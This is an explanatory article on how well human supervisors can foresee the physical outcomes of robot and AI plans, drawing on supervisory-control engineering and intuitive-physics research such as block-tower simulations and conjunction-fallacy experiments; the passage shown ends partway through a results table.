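# How well human supervisors foresee the physical consequences of robot and AI plans

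## What must a supervisor foresee when approving a robot's plan?

A robot, or the AI system that directs it, proposes a plan, such as fetching a cup, driving round a rock or putting a jug away. A human supervisor approves, rejects, corrects or stops what the system proposes. The supervisor has to predict what will physically happen if the robot carries out the plan, usually before anything has moved.

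Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Space Telerobotics* (Fong, Rochlis Zumbado and colleagues, 2013) places it at the opposite end of a scale from manual control, in which a person drives the robot's motors directly, for instance with a joystick. Under supervisory control, the person gives commands from time to time, watches, and steps in only when necessary. Its example is Spirit and Opportunity, the NASA rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. Controllers on Earth sent sequences of commands every day and received recorded data back. A signal can take tens of minutes to travel to Mars and back, so the controllers could not stop a wheel that had just begun to slip and had to foresee such trouble to prevent it.

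A supervisor who stands next to a robot arm has an easier task but still needs foresight. A jug that falls off a 90 cm table reaches the floor in about 0.43 seconds, so a stop button helps only if the supervisor presses it before the jug falls.

### A tray, a jug and a shelf

Take an everyday case. A robot arm grips the edge of a tray on which a full jug of water stands. It slides the tray off a table and onto a shelf that adjoins the table at nearly the same height. The supervisor sees the plan and has to say yes or no. Plenty could go wrong:

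- The gripper slips off the tray, or lets go too early.
- The front of the tray catches on the lip of the shelf and stops dead while the jug carries on.
- The tray dips as it crosses the gap between table and shelf.
- The jug slides across the tray, tips over, or slops water over its rim.
- The jug's handle hits the side of the shelf.
- The shelf gives way under the weight.
- Everything arrives intact, and the jug now stands where a small child can pull it down.

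School mechanics shows how much the stability of a jug on a tray depends on numbers missing from the plan. The jug starts to slide when the tray's acceleration exceeds the friction coefficient times *g*, the acceleration of gravity (9.8 m/s²). It starts to tip when the acceleration exceeds *g* times the radius of its base divided by the height of its centre of mass. A jug with a base radius of 5 cm and a centre of mass 12 cm up therefore tips at about 4.1 m/s². On a smooth tray with a friction coefficient of 0.3, it slides first, at 2.9 m/s². On a rubber mat with a coefficient of 0.6, it would not slide until about 5.9 m/s², so it tips first.

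The water spills more easily than the jug tips over. Under a steady acceleration of only 1 m/s², the surface in a jug 10 cm across rises about 5 mm at the back wall, and a jerky start sends it higher. These figures assume a simplified jug and are not measurements on a robot. Still, a supervisor who worries about the jug falling over may well be overlooking a more likely problem, which is spilled water.

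### What the supervisor gets to see

The easiest form of plan to read is a list of steps. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026), a system that rebuilds a robot's surroundings as a simulation, represents a plan as a sequence of skills with preconditions. Picking up an object, for example, requires a free hand and an object nearby. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an interface for a two-armed tabletop robot, splits such skills into smaller steps. "Pick and place" becomes two moves, closing the gripper, four more moves, opening the gripper and a last move. These steps have settings such as which arm, which object and which pose (a position and an orientation), but none for force, friction or firmness of grip, and durations appear only where the robot pauses. In this form the tray plan would read "grasp tray, move tray to shelf, release tray" and would appear to have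 no flaws.

Supervisors may misjudge a plan if they read its steps as human actions. The plan "Pick up the mug, then open the fridge" works for a person with two hands but not for a robot with one. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that the participants in their study read skill names this way even though they knew the robot had a single arm, but the study did not test that explanation separately. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) argues more generally that a robot's explanation of its plan may be of little use to a non-expert whose picture of the task differs from the robot's internal model.

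More detail seems to help people feel informed, at least when they can act on it. Schroder and colleagues had 35 people plan kitchen tasks with three versions of their interface, all of which included a simulation. Participants rated the version with a full, editable list of steps as more transparent than the version with no list (4.77 against 4.34 on average). Showing only the high-level steps produced no significant gain over showing none. These ratings measure how clear the system felt, and a supervisor can feel well informed and still misjudge a plan's physical consequences.

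The plan for a robot that drives is often a route on a map. It specifies where the robot will go, but not how well its wheels will grip a wet floor or how far a tall load will sway in a turn.

A motion path is the equivalent for an arm. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a path as "an untimed trajectory", meaning that it gives the positions the arm will pass through but not when it will reach them. Whether the jug spills depends mostly on that timing. Say the slide is 60 cm long, and the arm speeds up evenly for the first half and slows down evenly for the second. Over ten seconds, that takes an acceleration of 0.024 m/s². Over one second, it takes 2.4 m/s² along the same line, and the water spills. Even with timing added, an animation of the arm alone doesn't show how objects respond. Schroder and colleagues fault earlier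 previews for this, since users could not spot an object that moved unintentionally or ended up in the wrong place.

A learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images, an instruction and the robot's current state into movements, is the hardest to inspect. It typically outputs an action chunk, which *MANGO* (2026) defines as a short run of commands covering the next stretch of time. The robot's controller works out the joint movements from these commands. There may be no plan to read, because a policy can act without a separate planner or a component that predicts what will follow (*Physical AI*, 2026). Designers can add a readable layer on top, and *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recommends a layered design where people need to understand the subtasks or correct the robot live. The supervisor then approves a subtask such as "move tray to shelf", but the network underneath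 determines how hard the robot pulls.

A plan in any of these forms may still change. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes systems that check a plan before execution and revise it during execution if an object has moved or an action has failed. This is sensible engineering, but it means the robot may carry out a different plan from the one the supervisor approved.

### Four judgements that people run together

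"Can you tell what the robot is going to do?" sounds like a single question. It hides at least four.

One thing a supervisor must foresee is the robot's next movement, such as whether the arm will pull the tray or lift it. Even this action prediction can be hard with a learned policy. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) found that all six trained policies it covered acted by default in situations where a robot should hold still, such as when it has received no instruction.

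Outcome prediction means foreseeing what the movement will cause, such as whether the jug will stay upright and the water will stay in it. People may do this by mental simulation, running an approximate model of the event in the mind. A physics engine, which is software that computes the motion of objects step by step, does something similar. Gauthier and colleagues distinguish a plan that halts because some step cannot run from a plan in which every step runs but the result may still be wrong. A spilled jug is a failure of the second kind, while automatic checks of step lists tend to be better at catching the first. The plan checker in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), for example, has instructions to flag a drawer that is already open, an object that the robot places before picking it up, or a container that it closes before putting anything in, but the tray plan has none of these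 errors.

Failure detection means noticing during execution that something is going wrong. The supervisor now has new evidence, such as a tray that has stopped moving, but very little time. Predicting outcomes well helps people know where to look. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, give the example of a robot putting a vase on a shelf. Someone who knows that the robot may drop the vase can stand ready to catch it.

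Finally, the supervisor must judge whether the outcome is acceptable, and two supervisors who agree on every physical fact can still disagree about that. One may accept a few drops on the tray when the other would not. In one test by Gauthier and colleagues, a language model acting as judge rejected a plan for slicing vegetables because the robot used the knife, and left it, within about 0.75 m of a person. This would endanger someone standing nearby even if the robot sliced every vegetable perfectly.

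If a researcher asks only "would you approve this plan?", they can't tell whether a wrong answer came from misjudging the movement, misjudging the jug, or minding a puddle less than the researcher does.

### Legible and predictable motion

Robotics has a well-developed theory of motion that people can follow, but it is not a theory of foreseeable consequences. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that earlier work had tended to merge. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define legible motion as motion that lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, and predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

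The motion people expect from a robot can differ from the motion that reveals its goal early. If two cups stand close together, anyone would expect a straight reach toward the right-hand one, but for most of the way the robot could be heading for either cup. A reach that swings out to the right reveals the goal early but is less expected.

The theory assumes that people expect efficient movement, and it gives each trajectory ξ a cost C[ξ]. For tabletop reaching, the cost is half the integral of squared velocity over the motion. Predictability is exp(−C[ξ]), so lower-cost movements are more predictable. For legibility, the model uses Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal G, given the movement so far, is proportional to P(ξ | G) × P(G), which is how likely the movement would be if G were the goal, times how likely G was to begin with. Dragan and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders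 alongside a robot and work out which cup it was reaching for. When the cups were close together, legible motion cut the time this took by 33% compared with predictable motion.

But those formulas use only the robot's movement and a set of possible goals, so both scores are the same for a given movement whether the jug is full or empty. Legibility and predictability are about action prediction. A smooth, straight pull toward the shelf would score well on both, yet a supervisor could predict every centimetre of it correctly and still be surprised by what the water does. The wide swing that makes a goal obvious may even be worse for a full jug, since it adds sideways acceleration. Conversely, an arm that moves erratically over an empty table is hard to predict but harmless.

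### How to score a supervisor

A supervisor can let through a plan that would fail or do harm (a miss), or reject or correct a sound one (a false alarm). How much each error matters depends on the base rate, the share of proposed plans that would fail if nobody intervened.

Suppose a supervisor reviews 1,000 plans, catches 80% of the bad ones and rejects 10% of the good ones. The table shows the results when 5% of the plans are bad and when 40% are.

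| Of 1,000 plans | Base rate 5% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 50 | 400 |
| Bad plans rejected | 40 | 320 |
| Bad plans approved (misses) | 10 | 80 |
| Good plans rejected (false alarms) | 95 | 60 |
| Approved in total | 865 | 620 |
| Share of approved plans that fail | 1.2% | 12.9% |
| Share of rejected plans that were bad | 30% | 84% |

The supervisor is equally skilled in both columns, but an approval is far less reliable in the second. In the first column, the supervisor prevents 40 of the 50 failures but can look incompetent, because the other 95 of their 135 rejections were needless. They also judge only 895 of the 1,000 plans correctly, while approving every plan would be right for 950 but let through all 50 failures. If every rejection does the same harm, whether or not the plan was bad, the supervisor is worth having once a failure does more than about 3.4 times as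 much harm as a rejection (135 rejections for 40 failures prevented).

Base rates vary widely. In the published robot evaluations that Sheidlower and colleagues used, models from around 2024 had an average success rate of about 66% across 16 household tasks. The base rate also depends on whether plans are revised before a person sees them. In simulated tests by Gauthier and colleagues on deliberately hard tasks, 24% of GPT-5's first plans succeeded, and 88% did after rounds of automatic feedback. If the supervisor from the table reviewed the first plans, 41% of the approved ones would fail, compared with about 3% if they reviewed the revised plans.

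That last figure is probably too favorable. It holds only if the supervisor still catches 80% of the bad plans, but the faults that an automatic check misses may well be the ones that are hard to see.

Very reliable robots pose a different problem, because a supervisor's false alarms can far outnumber the mistakes caught. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) notes that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. If the same supervisor had to approve each movement, they would miss 20 of those mistakes and raise 990 false alarms, about twelve for every mistake caught. Probably no one could keep up this workload for a week.

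A supervisor who says how confident they are, as well as yes or no, can also be judged on calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches the share of their predictions that prove right. When a well-calibrated supervisor gives plans a 90% chance of success, about 90% of them succeed. If only 70% do, the supervisor is overconfident. Calibration alone is not enough, because if 5% of plans fail, a supervisor who gives every plan a 95% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but identifies none of the bad ones.

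Supervisors can choose how confident they must be before approving a plan. A supervisor who approves only when very sure will have fewer misses and more false alarms, and the right threshold depends on what is at stake. A 90% chance that nothing spills may be high enough for a jug of water but far too low for a jug of boiling soup.

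## How do people predict what objects will do?

People who see a full jug on a moving tray can usually say within a second or two, without using a formula, what is likely to happen to it. Cognitive scientists disagree about how people do this. The leading theory is that they rely on a mental simulation that works much like the physics engine in a video game. Critics think people rely largely on rules, visual cues and other shortcuts.

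The dispute matters for supervisors because mental simulations and rules fail differently. A simulation goes wrong if it starts from a bad guess about a jug's weight, while a rule such as "wide things don't tip" can be wrong even when the supervisor sees the jug clearly. The experiments used blocks, balls and flat shapes on screens, not robots, so applying their results to supervisors is an inference.

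### A physics engine in the mind

Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the brain builds working models of the world and runs them to see what will happen. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, turned this idea into a program whose answers they could compare with people's. They call the supposed mechanism an "intuitive physics engine", and their program imitates it in five steps:

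1. **Estimate the scene.** The program holds a three-dimensional model of the objects, including their shapes, positions and masses.
2. **Add noise.** It shifts each object by a random amount, because a viewer cannot see exactly where things are. It also adds a small random force, which stands for a breeze or a bump that the viewer thinks possible.
3. **Run the physics forward.** A standard physics engine moves the objects in short time steps under gravity, friction and collisions.
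4. **Repeat.** The program goes back to the estimated scene, draws fresh noise and runs the physics again.
5. **Average.** It puts a question to the end state of each run and averages the answers.

For the question "Will this tower fall?", the answer from one run is the share of blocks that fell. The judgement after *N* runs is the average of these answers, (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ) / *N*, where *q*ᵢ is the answer from run *i*. The same runs can be used to answer other questions, such as which way the blocks will fall. This flexibility is much of the theory's appeal, since people can say whether an unfamiliar stack of dishes will topple, in which direction, and what it will hit.

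The program has only three adjustable settings for what the viewer doesn't know: the size of the position error, the size of the possible bump, and the assumed ratio between the weights of heavy and light objects. It starts from the objects' true positions and adds random error to them, so it doesn't model how people build a scene from an image.

### The block towers

In the first experiment, 13 people looked at pictures of 60 towers, each a random stack of ten blocks, and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the tower would fall. They judged every tower six times and saw the correct result after each answer. The program matched their ratings best when the position error was 20% of a block's shorter side and the possible bump was about as strong as a light tap.

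Battaglia and colleagues then kept those noise settings and changed the task. They asked which way a tower would fall. They also made some blocks ten times as heavy as others, marking the difference by colour. In the last task, they showed red and yellow blocks on a table, sometimes with low barriers at its edges, and asked which colour would mostly end up on the floor if something bumped the table. For this task, they raised the strength of the imagined bump to suit the question.

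The table gives the correlation between the program's answers and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows what happened when the researchers removed one ingredient from the program.

| Question | Full program | Program with one ingredient removed |
|---|---|---|
| Will it fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 (no noise) |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 (no noise) |
| Will it fall, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.80 | 0.63 (all blocks equally heavy) |
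| Which way, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.78 | 0.41 (all blocks equally heavy) |
| Which colour falls after a bump from an unknown direction? | 0.89 | 0.68 (no barriers) |
| Which colour falls after a bump from a known direction? | 0.86 | 0.64 (no barriers) |

The heavy and light blocks make a particularly good test because some towers came in pairs with identical shapes but with the two kinds of block swapped. People's answers changed within a pair, and tended to change in the same way as the program's. The evidence that people used the direction of the bump is weaker. Ignoring the direction lowered the correlation only from 0.86 to 0.82, which could be chance, although people's answers did shift between directions in roughly the way the program predicted.

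These correlations measure how well the program matches people's judgments, not how accurate those judgments are. In the first experiment, people's yes-or-no answers matched the true outcome only 66% of the time, when a coin toss would score 50%, and they did not improve over six rounds of feedback. The towers were deliberately hard to judge. Everyday stacks tend to be more clearly stable or unstable, so people probably do better than 66% with ordinary objects. But a plan that reaches a supervisor because it is borderline may be closer in difficulty to the towers than to everyday stacks.

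One tower looked certain to fall but stayed up. Its blocks were balanced so delicately that almost any small shift would have brought it down, and both the program and the people rated it among the least stable. According to this theory, people judge whether a range of similar scenes would stay up, rather than the exact scene in front of them.

### A block near the edge

Errors in judging an object's position can lead people to mispredict whether it will fall. Suppose a robot places a block on a shelf with its centre of mass 1 cm inside the supporting edge, so the block will stay there. A viewer judges its position with an error whose standard deviation is 2 cm, meaning that about two-thirds of errors are smaller than 2 cm.

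Each mental run starts from a position drawn at random around the true one. The run shows a fall if the error is more than 1 cm in the direction of the edge. That is half a standard deviation, and 31% of a bell curve lies beyond that point:

P(one run shows a fall) = P(Z < −1/2) ≈ 0.31

P(four independent runs all show no fall) = (1 − 0.31)⁴ ≈ 0.23

Here Z is a standard normal variable. A supervisor who imagines the scene once and relies on the result will reject this sound placement 31% of the time. If the supervisor imagines it four times and rejects the placement when any run shows a fall, the rejection rate rises to 77%.

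The cautious rule helps when the block really is unsafe. If its centre of mass lies 1 cm outside the edge, a single run wrongly shows it staying put 31% of the time, while four runs all do so less than 1% of the time. So two supervisors with the same eyesight and the same mental physics can have very different rates of misses and false alarms, depending on how many runs they make and what they do when the runs disagree.

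A better view helps with both kinds of error. If the supervisor walks round to the side of the shelf and cuts the position error from 2 cm to 0.5 cm, a single mental run gives the wrong answer only about 2% of the time. More thinking can't replace a better view, especially since real mental runs may not be independent. If the supervisor misjudges the position at first glance and starts every run from that mistake, four runs that agree are no more reliable than one.

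A supervisor who imagines a block falling isn't always wrong. If the robot aims for a spot 1 cm inside the edge and its placement error has a standard deviation of 2 cm, 31% of its blocks will fall. The supervisor's imprecise mental picture then happens to give the right failure rate.

Relying on only a few mental runs is a more serious weakness when failures are uncommon. If a plan fails 5% of the time because of small differences in grip or friction, four runs will all show success 81% of the time, even if the supervisor's mental runs reproduce those odds exactly. The supervisor would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Someone who judges a plan by counting successes in four runs also can't arrive at any estimate between 75% and 100%, so they can't tell a plan that works 90% of the time from one that works 99% of the time.

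### Where the noise comes from

The block-tower program modeled uncertainty about the starting scene and the possible bump. Smith and Vul (2013) asked whether the motion people imagine is also noisy, in *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics* (reprinted in Smith's 2015 thesis, *Principles underlying human physical prediction*). The question matters for supervisors because a better camera would reduce errors in seeing the scene but not in imagining how it unfolds.

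In the experiment, 52 students played a game like the early video game Pong. A ball crossed the screen for two-thirds of a second, then disappeared behind a grey rectangle, where it travelled another 600, 800 or 1,000 pixels and bounced off the walls up to twice. The students had to move a paddle to where the ball would arrive. They caught 44% of the balls, compared with 11% expected by chance. They caught 69% when the path was shortest and had no bounces, and 32% when it was longest and had two.

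Smith and Vul fitted several models to three-quarters of the trials and tested them on the rest. One had errors only in the ball's starting position and direction. Another had errors only in the motion, so that the imagined ball wobbled as it travelled and left each wall at a slightly wrong angle. Higher scores mean better predictions of where people put the paddle:

| Model | Score on the remaining trials |
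|---|---|
| Errors in both starting point and motion | 2,588 |
| Errors in motion only | 2,568 |
| Errors in starting point only | 2,197 |
| No physics: the right answer plus typical errors for each type of trial | 2,326 |

Errors in the imagined motion explained nearly all the results. This finding is less certain than the scores suggest, because a wobble along the way can look like a wrong starting direction, and Smith and Vul say they cannot tell whether errors in starting direction are needed to explain the results. The ball was also easy to see against a plain background, and errors in seeing would presumably matter more in a cluttered kitchen.

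On the shortest path, a single bounce raised the typical spread of people's answers from 65 to 111 pixels. Each contact in the tray plan is similar to a bounce: the gripper closes, the tray meets the shelf, and the jug shifts. If mental physics is noisiest at contacts, supervisors will predict a long, smooth carry better than a short one that bumps into something, although this guess is not based on any robot experiment.

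The students also placed the paddle too close to the middle of the screen, and more so as the task grew harder. Their average answer moved 24% of the way to the centre in the easiest condition and 84% in the hardest. No amount of noise in the physics could reproduce this, so Smith and Vul added a general expectation that balls end up near the middle. The model weighs the two sources by their precision:

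prediction = (*m*/*a*² + *s*/*b*²) / (1/*a*² + 1/*b*²)

Here *m* is the middle of the screen, *s* is the average end point of the mental runs, *a* is the spread of the expectation, and *b* is the spread of the runs. When *a* and *b* are equal, the prediction lies halfway between *m* and *s*. As the runs become more scattered, the prediction moves closer to *m*.

If supervisors do something similar, they will judge a complicated plan more by what usually happens than by what that plan will do. A supervisor who has seen fifty trays arrive safely may approve the fifty-first without really predicting what will happen to it. Relying on past outcomes can be a sensible response to uncertainty, but it is least useful when the plan is unusual.

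### How many times people run the scene

Researchers can't observe mental simulations directly, so they infer how many a person runs for each judgement. Battaglia and colleagues compared how much each person's answers varied across repeated viewings of the same tower with how much the program's answers varied. The program's answers vary less when each one averages more runs. People's answers varied roughly as much as the program's did when it averaged about three to seven runs per judgement.

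Hamrick, Smith and colleagues (2015) used response times in *Think again?* to test whether people run more mental simulations when the outcome is uncertain. They showed 320 people a ball moving in a box, hid the ball, and asked whether it would go through a hole in the wall. The ball's path went through or missed the hole either narrowly or by a wide margin. Participants got 72% of the answers right and took about a second on average. They were slower when they disagreed more with one another, as one would expect if they kept simulating until the evidence was clear enough.

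The model behind this is a stopping rule. A person counts the runs that end with the ball in the hole and the runs that end with a miss, and answers when one count leads the other by *T*. If each run shows "in" with probability *p*, the chance of answering "in" is *p*ᵀ / (*p*ᵀ + (1 − *p*)ᵀ). The best fit was a lead of two, which takes between two and four runs on average. For the block 1 cm inside the edge, this rule would lower the false alarm rate from 31% to 17% and take an average of 3.5 runs.

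The evidence for this rule is weaker than the good fit suggests. A model with one run per judgement predicted people's answers slightly better (a correlation of 0.80 against 0.77). The case for several runs rests on response times. The one-run model could not explain why some trials took longer than others with the same number of bounces, while the model with a lead of two could explain a little of that variation.

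Such a rule is an efficient way to find out whether success is more likely than failure, but a supervisor needs to know how likely failure is. Suppose a plan fails 10% of the time and the supervisor's mental runs reflect that accurately. In 81% of cases, the first two runs both show success, and the supervisor stops without having imagined a failure. The supervisor ends up predicting failure in only about 1% of cases. Overlooking a 10% risk of failure may be acceptable with a jug of water, but not with a jug of boiling soup.

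Hamrick and colleagues point out that stopping early makes sense over many judgements if each run of a mental simulation takes time. But the runs in their own experiment seem to have been quick. In their fitted model, a run takes about 46 milliseconds, plus 64 for each bounce. Taken literally, this means 59 runs of a one-bounce scene would take six or seven seconds. It is not known whether people can keep up independent runs for that long. If they can, a supervisor who deliberately looks for ways a plan could fail might learn a good deal more from imagining it than one who answers as soon as they feel sure.

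### Simplified objects

Game software often keeps two versions of each object, a detailed one for drawing it and a rough one for calculating collisions. People may do the same. Balaban and Ullman (2025) argue in *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition* that this split applies to mental simulation in general.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments by Li and colleagues (2023), which Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026) describe and reanalyse in *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning*. In one experiment, 178 people watched an irregular flat shape move towards a stationary one and pressed a key when they thought the two had touched. The stationary shape vanished partway through. The videos came in pairs with the same speed and true collision time, but the moving shape met a hollow side of the stationary shape in one video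 and a bulging side in the other. People responded about 31 milliseconds earlier for the hollow side, as if they had partly filled in the hollow. In another experiment, 50 people had to notice whether a shape had gained a small triangle, and they missed it more often inside a hollow than on a bulge.

The shape people seem to use lies somewhere between the object's true outline and a rubber band stretched around it. The effect is small, averaging 31 milliseconds, and flat shapes are very different from crockery, but many household objects need a hollow to work, such as the opening in a jug's handle. A supervisor who mentally fills in that opening may expect a gripper finger to hit the handle when the finger will pass through, or may not foresee that a hook on the shelf could slip into the opening and pull the jug over.

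A robot may represent the same object differently from its supervisor. Gizdov and colleagues trained image-segmentation networks, which mark out the objects in a picture, and compared the networks' shapes with those implied by people's behaviour. The networks matched people best partway through training. By the end, they traced outlines more finely than people appear to. A robot with such a network might plan a route through a gap that its supervisor thinks is blocked. The match doesn't show how the brain simplifies objects, because simple geometric smoothing of the true outlines reproduced the human effect equally well.

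People may also leave whole objects out. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, who are proponents of the theory, suggest in their review *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference* that the mind simulates only the objects that move and bear on the question. That keeps the work manageable, but accidents often involve something that seemed irrelevant. A supervisor who pictures only the tray and the jug will not foresee a collision with a cup further along the shelf.

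### The case against simulation

Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, accept that people sometimes simulate but think simulation is "at most a small part of a larger system". Their main objection is that people make large, systematic errors that an accurate physics engine with some noise would not make, such as expecting a ball to keep curving after it leaves a curved tube. They add that people's accuracy varies widely between tasks that involve the same physics. They find it implausible that untrained people have the rich scientific knowledge needed to simulate some everyday events.

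Smith, Hamrick and colleagues reply that the well-known errors mostly appear when researchers use abstract diagrams or ask people to explain a principle. Such questions may engage a separate, rule-based way of thinking, while realistic scenes engage the engine. This reply is reasonable, and some brain-imaging results fit it, but it makes the theory harder to refute because its defenders can always attribute an error to the rule-based system. To be useful for supervisors, the theory would have to predict which system a given plan will engage.

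Davis and Marcus also object to the narrow range of tests. Modern experiments mostly use rigid objects in tidy arrangements, whereas older work looked at ropes, pulleys, gears and liquids. In one older study, Hegarty (1992) tracked people's eyes as they worked out how a pulley system would move, and concluded that they traced the motion from one part to the next instead of picturing the whole system. That method would not work for a collapsing tower, where a force at one end can affect the other end at once. People cannot simulate everything together while also going part by part, so either the mind has more than one method or one of these accounts is wrong.

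The clearest evidence that people don't rely only on mental simulation comes from problems with an obvious answer. In a 2013 experiment by Smith, Dechter and colleagues, people watched a ball bounce around a table and continuously predicted whether it would reach a red or a green target first. A simulation model fitted most of their answers. But on some tables, walls enclosed the ball so that any path led to the same target first. People saw this much sooner than the model predicted. They seem to have noticed that the ball was trapped, without simulating its bounces. Similarly, a supervisor who sees a robot lower a jug into a deep crate can be sure that the jug won't roll off the table, without picturing how it might move inside the crate.

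### What would tell the accounts apart

A good match between a simulation program and people's average answers is weaker evidence of mental simulation than it seems. Davis and Marcus give the example of a ball swinging on a string that is then cut. A physics engine can compute the landing point in small steps, and a formula can compute it directly. Both give the same answer, so a researcher who records only answers can't tell which method a person used.

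Graded, uncertain predictions don't show whether people simulate, follow rules or do both, either. *When it all falls down*, a study of how intuitive physics relates to spatial skills, notes that predictions would probably be graded in all three cases. Representing shapes coarsely is also consistent with all three, since someone who applies a rule about clearance still needs some idea of an object's outline.

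The results from the paired towers with swapped weights rule out any method that looks only at shape. Battaglia and colleagues tried to predict people's answers from combinations of visible features, such as the number, position and height of the blocks. This did worse than simulation in all five experiments, even in a follow-up where every tower was equally tall. That is evidence against the features they tested, but people could still be using other shortcuts. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues report that a method based on memory, which averages about 50 similar past collisions, does as well as people at telling which of two colliding objects is heavier. They doubt that memory would work for towers, because there are too many possible arrangements for anyone to have seen a close match.

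Response times provide more evidence about how people predict motion than their answers do. In the experiment by Hamrick and colleagues, each bounce added about 150 milliseconds to the response time, beyond the delay expected from the extra uncertainty. People who simulate the motion step by step should show this delay, but so should people who work out each bounce with a rule about angles, so the finding favours step-by-step methods in general rather than simulation in particular. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* identifies the central question as whether the brain keeps updating the objects' state over short intervals, and mentions experiments in which people seemed to rely on a learned shortcut from what they saw to what they did.

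Several researchers on the simulation side now favour a mixed account. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023) concede that block towers are a convenient choice for their side, because simple rules are hard to apply to such irregular stacks. In *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*, they propose that the mind seeks a good enough answer with the least effort, using rules where they are easy to apply and simulation elsewhere. Sosa, Gershman and Ullman (2022), in *Combining mental simulation and abstract reasoning explains people's reaction time in an intuitive physics task*, found signs of both in how long people took to answer. Gizdov and colleagues cite a 2025 article by the same group as evidence that people blend the two according to the situation.

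*A Simulation-Heuristics Dual-Process Model for Intuitive Physics* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines when people switch from mental simulation to a simpler rule. Participants predicted how far someone would have to tilt a container before marbles poured out. A simulation matched their answers in the simpler cases, but a linear rule matched them better once the simulation had to run past a certain time. This would be a problem for supervisors, because simulation would probably be most useful for the plans that take longest to simulate mentally.

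The mixed account seems to be the best supported. Pure simulation does not explain the results for the trapped ball or the marbles, but the results for the paired towers are hard to explain without something like simulation. The mixed account is also the easiest to fit to any result, unless it specifies when people switch methods.

One thing that may decide the method is how someone presents the problem. Schwartz and Black (1996), whose work Davis and Marcus review, asked people whether a knob on one gear would meet a groove on another. A realistic drawing encouraged people to picture the gears turning, and a schematic one encouraged them to compare lengths along the rims. Schwartz (1999) asked which of two equally tall glasses, one narrow and one wide, filled to the same level, must tilt further before it pours. Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong. People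 who imagined tilting them did much better. (The answer is the narrow one.)

A supervisor may see a robot's plan as text, such as "move tray to shelf", or as an animation of the tray. The evidence from gears and glasses is limited, but it suggests that supervisors who read the text are more likely to rely on a rule such as "trays go on shelves", and that they should picture what the water will do.

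## Where do people's physical predictions go wrong?

How well people predict physical events depends on the scene and on the question they are asked. The same person can place a bucket to catch a falling ball and, minutes later, draw the ball falling along an impossible path. As with the block towers, none of the experiments involved a robot.

### False beliefs about moving objects

When a ball rolls out of a curved tube lying flat on a table, nothing pushes it sideways any longer, so it travels in a straight line. Many people expect it to keep curving. In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked university students to draw the path of a moving object in several situations. Over half had striking misconceptions, and many believed that an object can follow a curve with no outside force acting on it.

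People don't simply outgrow this mistake. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, while school-aged children made more mistakes. Children may pick up the false belief around the age they start forming general ideas about motion, and many adults still hold it.

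People make a related mistake about carried objects, which matter more for robots. Something dropped from a moving carrier keeps the carrier's forward speed as it falls, but people often expect it to fall straight down. In *The development of beliefs about falling objects*, Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985) asked children where a ball would land if it rolled off a table or dropped from a moving model train. The youngest children generally thought it would fall straight down in both cases. Older children did better with the ball that rolled off the table.

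A supervisor who expects an object dropped by a moving robot to fall straight down will worry about the wrong part of the floor. If a robot moving at 1 m/s drops a cup from a height of 90 cm, the cup lands about 43 cm ahead of where the robot released it. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that people also have misconceptions about when a thrown object speeds up and when it moves fastest.

Adults judge an object's motion much better when they can see it, and many misjudge the path when they can't. *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion* summarises earlier work in which a falling object looked natural to adults only if it sped up, and an object dropped from a moving carrier looked natural only if it followed a parabola. A supervisor may therefore notice that a fall looks odd without having been able to foresee it, which helps with detecting failures more than with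 predicting outcomes.

The classic studies may also make people's physical predictions seem worse than they are. In *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation*, Bates, Yildirim and colleagues (2018) point out that in many of these studies the largest group of participants, and often a majority, gave answers that fit Newton's laws. The wrong answers attracted attention because they were so consistent.

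### A compound event that seems likelier than one of its parts

"The jug slides and the water spills" can't be more likely than "the water spills", because the water spills in every case the longer description covers. People still make this kind of mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The best-known example describes a politically active woman called Linda. In the original study, 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

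In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) looked for the same error in physical predictions. In their first experiment, 60 people watched clips in which a sphere fell towards a hole in the grass while a cannonball flew across the scene. Each clip stopped after about 0.7 seconds, before the two could meet. Participants estimated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass. In another showing of the same scene, they estimated the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. Filler scenes separated the two showings, and hardly anyone noticed the repetition.

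The compound event received the higher average rating, and it did so again in two further experiments:

| Scene | People | Average rating, single event | Average rating, compound event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannonball and sphere | 60 | 37.4% | 44.7% |
| Cannonball and sphere, three wordings | 180 | 39.4% | 46.5% |
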